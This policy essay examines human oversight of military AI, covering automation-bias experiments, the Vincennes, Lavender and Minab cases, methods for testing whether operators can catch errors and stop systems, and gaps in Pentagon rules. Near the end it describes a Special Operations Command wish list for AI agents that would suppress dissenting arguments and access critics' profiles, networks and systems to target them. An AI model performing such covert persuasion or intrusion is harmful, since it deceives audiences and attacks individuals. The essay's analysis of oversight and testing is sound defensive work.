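Supervisors can also lose vigilance. Someone who has watched 300 correct outputs in a row has little reason to look hard at the next one, and attention drifts during monotonous work even when people try to concentrate. More reliable software can therefore weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

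People who supervise automated systems can gradually lose the skills they need to work without them. An analyst who spends two years approving images that software has already labelled gets little practice at finding launchers in unlabelled ones, and will need that skill most when the software fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". There is little public evidence on how quickly it affects military analysts who use AI.

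People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. This can be just as dangerous as trusting it too much if the machine correctly identifies an aircraft as an airliner and the operator doesn't believe it.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal publication 2024) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias in security decisions. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, decided whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

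In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers described the source of the advice as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was correct or incorrect at random.

People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, while the chance was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. People who got every practice round of the task right switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

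However, the advice was sometimes right, so many people who switched were correcting a mistake rather than showing bias. The curve mainly describes who is easily swayed by AI, and the differences along it are modest.

The 2026 experiment came closer to measuring errors by people with military training. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9% for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

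This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training works. The cadets were better at the task to begin with. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for this difference in skill, but they couldn't separate the effect of training from other differences between West Point cadets and the public. The public also took the test three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI.

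The cadets paid more attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of trials when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The description made almost no difference for the matched public sample.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The number of trials they count almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds in which anyone received AI advice.

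Both experiments may underestimate automation bias in real targeting because participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees a box labelled "launcher" before looking at the vehicle never forms an independent view. The experiments also couldn't measure errors of omission, because they never tested whether participants would notice a problem the AI had failed to flag. The cadets took a survey of about 12 minutes for a little course credit, under conditions very different from those of a wartime night shift.

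### Time pressure and what helps

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of people assessing pathology images with AI advice, offers some evidence on how time pressure changes people's use of AI. Time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but appeared to make it more severe. Participants' answers moved closer to the AI's advice, and when that advice was wrong, their performance fell by more than time pressure alone would explain.

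Time pressure also hurt participants' performance less when they had AI advice than when they worked alone. Both results make sense if hurried people rely more on advice, which helps when the advice is right and harms when it is wrong. The researchers caution that their simulation of time pressure may have affected the results. A pathology test also can't show how much worse a targeting officer would do with 30 seconds instead of ten minutes.

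People seem to supervise automated systems best when the design encourages them to think critically and verify the output independently, according to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti that Kahn and colleagues draw on. For a suspected launcher, the screen could show the raw video first and reveal the software's label only after the officer had recorded what they saw. The system could also require the officer to consult a source that the software hadn't used.

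Explanations are less dependable because they can increase misplaced trust when they are oversimplified or take a lot of mental effort, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation such as "Launcher, 94%, long chassis, raised tube" mostly restates the software's conclusion, though it may sound like evidence. An explanation is more useful if it gives the officer something to check, such as the date of the image.

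The cadets' results make training look promising, but a short introduction to AI might not be enough. In the nine-country experiment, people with a moderate background in AI were more easily swayed than those with almost none. Teaching people how often a particular system fails, and on what, would probably help more than teaching them about AI in general, though neither aircraft experiment tested such a course.

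All these measures take time. An officer who examines the video properly before seeing the label may need nearly as long as one working without AI, so the software would save much less time than intended.

### How review errors add up

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones. Under pressure, the same reviewer catches only 20% of the wrong ones and still rejects 5% of the right ones.

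| | No review | Careful review | Rushed review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 100 | 40 | 80 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Share of approved recommendations that are wrong | 10% | 4.5% | 8.6% |

The rushed reviewer lets through twice as many errors as the careful one. But a commander might not notice the difference, because with either reviewer more than nine in ten approved targets are correct. The commander is more likely to notice the refusals. The rushed reviewer refuses 65 recommendations, 45 of them wrongly. A commander who looked into these refusals could reasonably conclude that the reviewer was mostly a hindrance, and press for more approvals.

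A second careful reviewer could reduce the 40 errors to 16, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were unrelated. If both relied on the same outdated photograph, the second might catch none of the errors the first had missed. The number of signatures on a target is therefore weak evidence of how well anyone checked it.

Better software can make a bigger difference than better review. If only 20 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, even the rushed reviewer would miss only 16 errors. But as errors become rarer, reviewers become less likely to look for them, so the catch rate could fall. And if faster software led a force to process 5,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, careful reviewers would still miss 200 errors at the original error rates. The same staff would also have a fifth of the time for each recommendation.

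### The Vincennes and the Patriot losses

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military planes used, and flew toward the ship. Members of the ship's crew reported that the plane was descending and sending a military identification code, but the data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, show that it was climbing and sending a civilian code.

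The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the crew's mistakes to stress and to an expectation of attack that distorted how they read the data.

Kahn and colleagues present the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected a correct output. "Aversion" may be too strong, since the crew seem to have misread their displays more than distrusted them. Either way, people had accurate data available and wrongly decided to fire.

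In Iraq in 2003, the Patriot, an American air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its identification of friendly aircraft, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to automated settings.

In the first accident, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base after the system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming towards them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British defence ministry's 2004 summary of its inquiry, they had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had little preparation for recognising false alarms. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the system's criteria for classifying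 missiles were too broad. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

Telling crews in general to trust their machines more, or to trust them less, would not have worked in both cases. More trust might have saved the airliner, but the Tornado might have been saved if the Patriot crew had trusted their system less. Both crews needed a quick way to check whether a particular output was right. The *Vincennes* crew could have reread the altitude on their displays, but the Patriot crew had very little other information with which to check the classification.

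### Lavender

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and people with high scores became potential targets. The list reportedly had as many as 37,000 names at one point, and intelligence officers knew the system was only about 90% accurate.

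According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence. One source called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp" and said they typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male.

If these accounts are right, that check could catch only the mistake of listing a woman. A male aid worker whose characteristics resembled a militant's would pass every time. If "90% accurate" means that nine in ten people on the list were militants, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were not.

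The IDF disputes this account. It told the Guardian that it attacks only military targets and operatives and follows the rules on proportionality and precautions. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the IDF's claim that Lavender is not a system but "simply a database" for comparing intelligence sources. The Conversation reports that the IDF also says analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

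Outsiders can't fully resolve the dispute because Abraham's sources are anonymous, Fortune could not verify their accounts, and no inquiry that could settle it has been published. Other sources in a London Review of Books article confirm that Lavender was widely used, but they don't establish how long officers spent on each name. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and attribute Lavender's use instead to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

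The two explanations are partly compatible, because commanders who accept a lower level of confidence also accept more mistakes, whether or not officers hurry. A rule requiring independent examination doesn't show how often officers followed it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that the reported haste, if real, probably came from automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue.

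More staff could have eased some of that pressure. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty officers working eight-hour days could finish the longer check in 39 days. That would have been too slow for the opening days of a war, but not for a campaign that lasted much longer.

Senior commanders may also have been poorly placed to notice mistakes. A former senior officer said reports to Israel's leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or AI, according to the NZ Herald. An internal audit had found that some AI tools misunderstood important Arabic slang, but a commander who didn't know a report came from such a tool would have had no reason to ask about its translation.

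### Did AI play a part in the Minab school strike?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck the school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies heavily on anonymous officials, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry.

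The original mistake was human. US intelligence still classified the school, which stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school.

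Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, later entered the site into the AI system Maven, along with other potential targets, before the attack. The site was among those recommended for the first day. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare target lists, but Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, also reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons.

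Officials involved in the inquiry said some staff relied too much on Maven's AI. These staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

AI played a part in the process that led to the Minab school strike, but the public evidence doesn't show that it mislabelled the school or decided to attack it. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* draws the same distinction and reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said people make the final decisions about what to attack. Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. But heise online's *Alleged US attack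 on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive role in selecting the school as a target.

If the officials are right about what staff expected, Minab was partly an error of omission, in which people took the software's lack of warnings as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The aircraft experiments couldn't measure this kind of error. Adding an approval step would not easily fix it either, because the next person to approve the target sees the same record and the same lack of warnings.

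Former military officials gave a different emphasis in March. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), they blamed the people who compile target lists over many years. They said reviewers would have looked at the target again in the last day or two before the strike, but had little reason to doubt it because their information was outdated. This largely fits the later findings about the database, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance on Maven, which the inquiry identified afterwards.

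Decisions made well above the reviewers' level also mattered. The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. Such reviews weren't mandatory but had become routine in recent years, though one might not have caught the mistake.

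United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted responsibility. Its advisers planned to hold back the inquiry's report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon apparently still hadn't released it by early December.

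Palantir has since added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This is closer to the safeguard that staff thought they had in February. It should help, but it also gives them a better reason to assume that a target without a warning is safe to approve.

### When people caught the mistake

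A false alarm during the Cold War shows that people can overrule a warning system under pressure. In November 1979, screens at the North American air defence command showed a large Soviet missile attack. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars that would have detected a real one, and found no missiles. A test scenario had got into the live warning system.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to advise his superiors. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had apparently detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

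Petrov and the officers in 1979 had evidence from outside the system they doubted. Each incident also involved a single extraordinary alarm, which is far easier to take seriously than the four-hundredth routine recommendation of a shift. Petrov later admitted that he hadn't been certain. His success is evidence that human judgment can work as a safeguard, but not that it works reliably.

Reviewers probably catch more mistakes than the public record suggests, because when they reject a bad target, nobody dies and there is usually no inquiry. The known cases therefore show some of the ways reviewers miss mistakes, but not how often they catch them.

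### Would people do better without the machine?

People make many targeting mistakes without AI. In August 2021, US forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. A fair test of AI-assisted targeting would compare it with how well people do without AI.

On some tasks, people have been more accurate than automated systems, though they also made mistakes. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that human analysts correctly identified objects 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, according to the Air Force Times. Those figures are old for AI, and current systems may do much better.

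Software can also check far more information than a person has time to read. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the Minab strike, because a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. This is plausible if the AI is used to look for reasons not to attack, which a system that ranks targets by military value won't necessarily do.

AI also makes it possible to attack many more targets. Before the war with Iran, 20 people in an American army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. A force could use that efficiency to give each target more attention or approve more targets.

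Selecting more targets with AI could lead to more mistakes even if accuracy improves. Suppose a staff working without AI selects 100 targets and gets 16 wrong. With AI, it selects 1,000 and gets 5% wrong. Its error rate falls by about two-thirds, but it makes 50 mistakes instead of 16.

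## How can human control be tested?

An armed force has to measure how many mistakes its reviewers would miss, because testing the software alone won't show this. Suppose a program identifies 95% of vehicles correctly, but reviewers catch only a fifth of its errors. About 4% of its labels will be wrong and get through. A second program is right only 92% of the time, but it presents its evidence more clearly, so reviewers catch three-quarters of its errors and only 2% of its labels are wrong and get through. The first program would score higher in a test of the software alone, even though using the second would result in half as many uncaught mistakes.

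### Stages of testing

Verification checks whether engineers built a system to its specification, while validation checks whether the system they specified does the job its users need. For the loitering munition that searches a box on a map, verification would test whether the munition turns back at the edge of the box. Validation would test whether drawing a box is a good way for an operator to keep the munition away from a village.

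Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still easily change the design. They might fly the munition over a range with dummy launchers and crane lorries, find out which ones it confuses, and retrain it. The Department of Defense has written guidance for this stage, including its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a separate guidebook on autonomous systems (2025).

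In operational testing, typical users work with the system in conditions close to those of war. The tests can also cover more than the operator. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) lists maintainers, help desks, training and support documents among the things that cyber tests may need to include. Operational testing is the stage most likely to expose nominal oversight, because a soldier on a fourth night shift may not know what a flashing amber box means, even if the engineer who helped design the screen does.

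### What must testers show about operators?

Before a weapon is fielded, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review to confirm that the weapon's controls, doctrine and training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate human judgment. A single test in which a well-rested expert stopped the weapon might meet this requirement, because the directive doesn't specify how often ordinary operators must succeed.

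The directive's general testing rules apply to every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whether or not it needs senior review and no matter how the military services buy it. But these rules mainly concern whether the weapon works as expected and resists interference. They don't explicitly require tests to show that operators can exercise judgment.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) focuses more on operators. It comes from the Pentagon's independent testing office, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, and covers AI-enabled systems in general, including software that only recommends targets. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret a system's actions, even outside the conditions it was built for, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent a bad outcome.

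Test organisations must also keep a set of data that developers never see. It can't share any examples with the training data, and it should include unfamiliar conditions. A program is then less likely to pass because it has learned something irrelevant, such as the snow in the background of wolf photos.

The manual gives no pass marks, so a test team could find that operators notice a third of unexpected behaviours and have no rule for calling that a failure. It also defines workload as how much work the system can handle, although it is often the operator who is overloaded. Testers could compensate with the cognitive and physiological measurements of operators that the manual recommends elsewhere.

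A larger gap is that the manual doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The office planned to add them once testing methods matured. The manual therefore covers an image classifier that spots launchers, but apparently not a language model that ranks them. It may be sensible not to prescribe methods that don't work yet, but NSPM-11 orders the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly, most of which are generative.

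### Measures that would expose nominal oversight

Testers could use five measures to find out whether a person really controls a system.

| Measure | How testers obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | Insert known mistakes and count how many operators reject | Operators reject wrong outputs hardly more often than right ones |
| Time from fault to intervention | Record when a fault starts and when the operator's action takes effect | The harm would often have happened first |
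| Success of the stop command | Order stops at random moments, including under jamming | The system carries on, or nobody can tell whether it stopped |
| Override rate against error rate | Compare the share of outputs people reject with the share that are wrong | People reject far fewer outputs than are wrong |
| Performance after hours of correct outputs | Plant errors both early and late in a shift | Operators catch far fewer errors late in the shift |

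Testers need to count both the errors a reviewer catches and the correct recommendations the reviewer blocks, because the share of errors caught means little by itself. A reviewer who rejects half of all recommendations at random will catch about half of the errors but also block about half of the correct recommendations.

Operators' average response time can seem adequate even if they sometimes respond too late. Suppose a drone strikes ten seconds after it picks the wrong target. If operators take six seconds on average to abort, but more than ten seconds in one case out of five, they will be too late to prevent a fifth of the wrong strikes. Tests should also measure the time until the drone has turned away, because a command can take time to reach it.

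The override rate is the easiest of these measures to collect, since most systems can log it during normal work. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and people reject only 2%, they can't be catching more than a fifth of the errors. But rejecting 10% wouldn't show that they catch every error, because some of the recommendations they reject might be correct. Someone also has to establish the true error rate, for example by having analysts examine a random sample of recommendations without a time limit.

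Because the loitering munition can't receive a stop command, testers would have to check whether it stays within the limits that the operator set before launch. They could place a target it would normally attack just outside the permitted area, or make its clock or navigation fail, and record whether it breaks off the attack.

### A trial with planted errors

In a hypothetical trial of software that finds rocket launchers in drone video, testers recruit 24 operators from ordinary units. Each operator reviews 400 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, with a little over a minute for each. Testers hide ten errors at random times among each operator's recommendations, which makes 240 in all. The video is a recording, and the operators' approvals don't go to any weapon.

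Some of the errors are wrong labels, such as a crane lorry marked as a launcher. Others are omissions, such as a correctly marked launcher with an unmarked school beside it, or a building whose record is years out of date. Every error must be detectable from the information an operator would have, so specialists first confirm that they can find each one without time pressure.

Testers should also set the pass mark before the test. Otherwise, managers who need to field the software by spring can decide afterwards that 55% was good enough. The pass mark should depend on how many errors the software makes and how much harm each would do.

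A second group of operators searches the same video without the software, which shows whether the software helps. On some shifts, an officer playing the commander complains about delays and asks why approvals are down. If operators catch far fewer errors on those shifts, they may not be able to use their formal authority to refuse.

Suppose the operators catch 150 of the 240 errors, or about 63%. If each catch were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about six percentage points. The true margin is wider because 24 people made all the decisions, and a few careless ones could lower the overall rate. The timing of the catches may be more useful than the total. If operators caught 80% of the errors in the first two hours but only 45% in the last two, the unit should probably shorten its shifts before it changes the software.

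The trial would probably make oversight look better than it is, because operators know someone is watching them and one recommendation in 40 contains a planted error. If the real error rate were one in 1,000, operators would have less reason to stay alert. But a trial at that rate would include only about ten errors across all 24 shifts, too few to measure much.

Airports reduce this problem by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, so that screeners never know when a test is coming. A targeting unit could similarly plant false targets in its exercises over many months. Doing this in live operations would be much more dangerous, because a planted target that slipped through the safeguards could get someone killed.

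### How many clean trials are enough?

Some failures, such as a stop command that doesn't work, should be so rare that testers hope to see none. Suppose the command fails at an unknown rate *p*, and testers send it *n* times without a failure. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

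Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

After 300 trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, they need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If the command really failed once in 1,000 times, 3,000 trials would all succeed only about 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the claim is true. If the command fails once during the trials, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to make the same claim.

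Even 1 in 1,000 isn't especially strict. A force that used the weapon 10,000 times could still expect up to ten failures.

Testers can send a radio command to a drone thousands of times, but they can't fire thousands of munitions. At a hypothetical price of $100,000 each, 3,000 munitions would cost $300 million, nearly as much as the Pentagon's operational test office received for all its work in 2026. Simulation is cheaper, and the manual allows it as a supplement to live tests if testers first check it against reality. But 3,000 simulated runs without a failure are evidence about the weapon only as far as the simulator matches it.

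The trials must also be independent, and often they aren't. Testers who take 3,000 video clips from 30 flights may have closer to 30 independent trials, because clips from one flight share the same weather, camera and terrain. Thirty trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

The claim is weaker still because the calculation applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If all 3,000 trials took place in a desert, they show very little about how the munition would perform in farmyards. In war, the enemy also won't present targets at random. An enemy who discovers that the munition mistakes a certain lorry for a launcher may park that lorry next to a hospital, and a failure that happened once in 3,000 trials could then happen every day.

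Software updates also limit what trials can show, because 3,000 clean trials of one version are, strictly speaking, evidence only about that version. If a company updates its model every month and a full set of trials takes six weeks, the evidence will always be about a model the force no longer uses. Even retraining on the same data can produce a model that behaves differently, as noted in the manual.

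To address this, Directive 3000.09 requires more tests after any change to check that critical safety features still work. Teams can run many of these tests automatically, but automatic tests can't show how operators will respond to a new version. If an update makes the software more accurate but changes the kind of mistake it makes, operators may keep looking for the old mistakes. A trial with planted errors would reveal this, but it takes people and time. Units should probably repeat such trials even when the software stays the same, because operators may have become less careful since the first one.

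Testers also have to measure the right thing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not match how it performs in operations. It recommends changing the measures as testers learn more. This is good advice for development, but a programme that can revise its measures late could also drop the ones it was failing.

### Who would run the tests?

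The armed services run most operational tests themselves, and the independent test office approves the plans for major programmes and evaluates the results. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over inadequately tested weapons, such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian positions from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he said the office had redundant functions that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year. By January 2026 the office had grown back to 45 positions, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The unit for land warfare, which would probably oversee an army munition, had shrunk from 19 positions to five.

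Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also lost a unit whose responsibilities included emerging technologies. Hegseth ended the office's contractor support within a week. The contractors included the Institute for Defense Analyses, which manages the department's test data, and the office's staff had trouble getting that data for about two months.

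Staff told the GAO that they had to cover more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and that this made troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The GAO didn't identify a case where this had happened, and it found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. Delay can also be dangerous, as Hegseth argues. But a trial with planted errors needs people who understand both the software and the operators' job, and they are hard to replace quickly.

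The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some left its oversight for ordinary reasons, such as being cancelled or completing their tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on the Pentagon's fast route for prototypes and urgent equipment. Its staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires testing for autonomous weapons on the fast route, but no independent office checks how well the services test most programmes there.

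The office may shrink again. The Pentagon asked Congress for $112.4 million for operational test and evaluation in 2027, down two-thirds from $336.1 million in 2026, according to its budget document *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (Department of War, 2026). Congress had not settled defence funding for 2027 by early December, so the cut was still a proposal. The 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

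Spending on the systems that need testing, by contrast, would rise. Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing in May that the budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones, would grow from $225 million to $55 billion, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. The $55 billion is nearly 500 times the request for the test office, though the comparison is rough because the services pay for many tests from their own budgets. Still, the Senate's draft defence bill would give the office more work on autonomous weapons while its budget fell.

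Outsiders are now less likely to learn what the tests find. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that members of Congress demanded an explanation. According to Lebanon24, which cites the magazine Responsible Statecraft, the Pentagon's reason was that adversaries could use AI to combine details from many reports and identify American weaknesses. This risk is plausible, especially for a report that describes how to fool a sensor. It is a weaker reason to withhold how many planted errors a crew caught, at least if the report doesn't describe the errors.

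### NSPM-11's testing orders

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 required the director of national intelligence and the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, to write standard methods for testing national security AI. They had until October 3, 2026, to submit the methods to two White House offices for review. The memorandum also ordered a plan for computing resources by September 3. The plan should include an AI test range.

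It is unclear whether officials met either deadline. The methods may never become public, because the order allows classified versions and calls for publication only "where appropriate". The September deadline was only for a plan for the range, and the range itself depends on funding from Congress.

Shared testing methods would help, since a service could no longer choose whichever test its software was likely to pass. But the order singles out methods for "high-security AI systems", gives a central role to an agency that specialises in signals intelligence and cybersecurity, and doesn't mention operators. The results could therefore be much better at showing whether an enemy can tamper with a model than whether a tired officer would notice its mistakes.

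The Council on Foreign Relations interprets the memorandum's standard as requiring agencies to test systems before deployment, monitor them in use and be able to cut them off as soon as something goes wrong. If officials adopted that reading, they would at least need to measure how quickly people notice a fault and how reliably they can stop the system.

### Can testers try out an influence system?

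Testers can fire a munition at a dummy launcher on a test range, but a range has no equivalent for the foreign public that an AI agent would try to persuade. The manual also offers little guidance on generative AI, which an agent that writes posts would use. Its parent document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), sets testing policy for the department's systems more generally.

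Testers could still measure how well people control what the agent publishes. They could run it on a closed copy of a social network and plant bad drafts, such as a false claim about a vaccine or a post that impersonates a real doctor, among those a reviewer sees. They could make the agent drift towards the wrong audience and time how long the staff take to notice. They could also order it to stop, then count the posts that still appear. An agent that publishes 20 posts a minute across many accounts could add up to 60 more if the command took three minutes to reach them all.

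Testing how the posts affect people would be much harder. Researchers could show them to paid volunteers, but the effects may be too small to detect. To reliably detect a shift in opinion from 50% to 51%, a conventional experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups. Volunteers also know they are in a study, and they don't see the posts repeatedly among messages from friends.

A cheaper option is to simulate the audience, using a language model to generate how thousands of a city's residents could react to each post. But testers would have to compare the simulation with how the city's real residents respond, which they don't know.

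A small live pilot would give more realistic evidence. The agent could post in one town while testers used a similar town for comparison. But the pilot would itself be an influence operation on people who hadn't agreed to it. Posts could spread to the comparison town or to another country, and deleting them wouldn't undo their effect on anyone who had read them.

A pilot would also be unlikely to reveal rare disasters, such as a rumour that sets off a riot. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 campaigns causes a disaster would take about 3,000 independent campaigns without one. A commander could therefore have good evidence that the staff can stop an agent from posting, but very little evidence of how much harm its posts might do before they stop it.

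## Which rules govern AI in influence operations?

In August 2025, journalists obtained a document in which US Special Operations Command sought AI agents to "increase the scale of influence operations". The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* describes it as a wish list of technology the command hoped to buy within five to seven years. The command wanted software that would collect and analyse what people were posting online and reply with messages that served American aims. It also wanted the software to "suppress dissenting arguments" and produce source material for friendly posts to cite. If someone tried to discredit the messages, the software was to be able to access that person's profiles, networks and systems, and use what it found to write a message aimed at them.

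The command argued that the online world moves too fast for military staff to engage an audience adequately, and that a purpose-built program could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

Dan Lessard, a spokesman for the command, replied that it develops and uses all its AI under the Defense Department's Responsible AI framework, which he said ensures accountability by "requiring human oversight and decision-making". He added that its online influence work follows US law and doesn't target the American public.

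The command may never get everything on its wish list. But the request and the reply are hard to reconcile. If staff are too slow to answer posts, they are also too slow to approve every answer that software writes. People would have to make their decision earlier, or review only some of the messages. Whether that is allowed depends on which rules apply.

### Why Directive 3000.09 doesn't apply

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 lists seven things it doesn't cover. The first is "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", and the last is autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that writes and publishes posts falls under the last. If the software also broke into a critic's accounts, which is one way to read the request for access to people's systems, that part would probably fall under the first.

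The directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force only when a weapon system applies it, and persuasion isn't force in the ordinary sense. Someone could still argue that, because the directive goes beyond lethal and kinetic force, it should cover psychological pressure too.

Some of the hardware also falls outside the directive. Deppen reports in *The Invisible Front* that army psychological operations soldiers at a training centre in Louisiana have used a small drone to drop loudspeakers that broadcast messages. Even if the drone chose where to drop them, the directive would not apply, because it also excludes unarmed platforms.

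An influence agent therefore needs no senior review, and the directive's duties on design and training don't apply to it.

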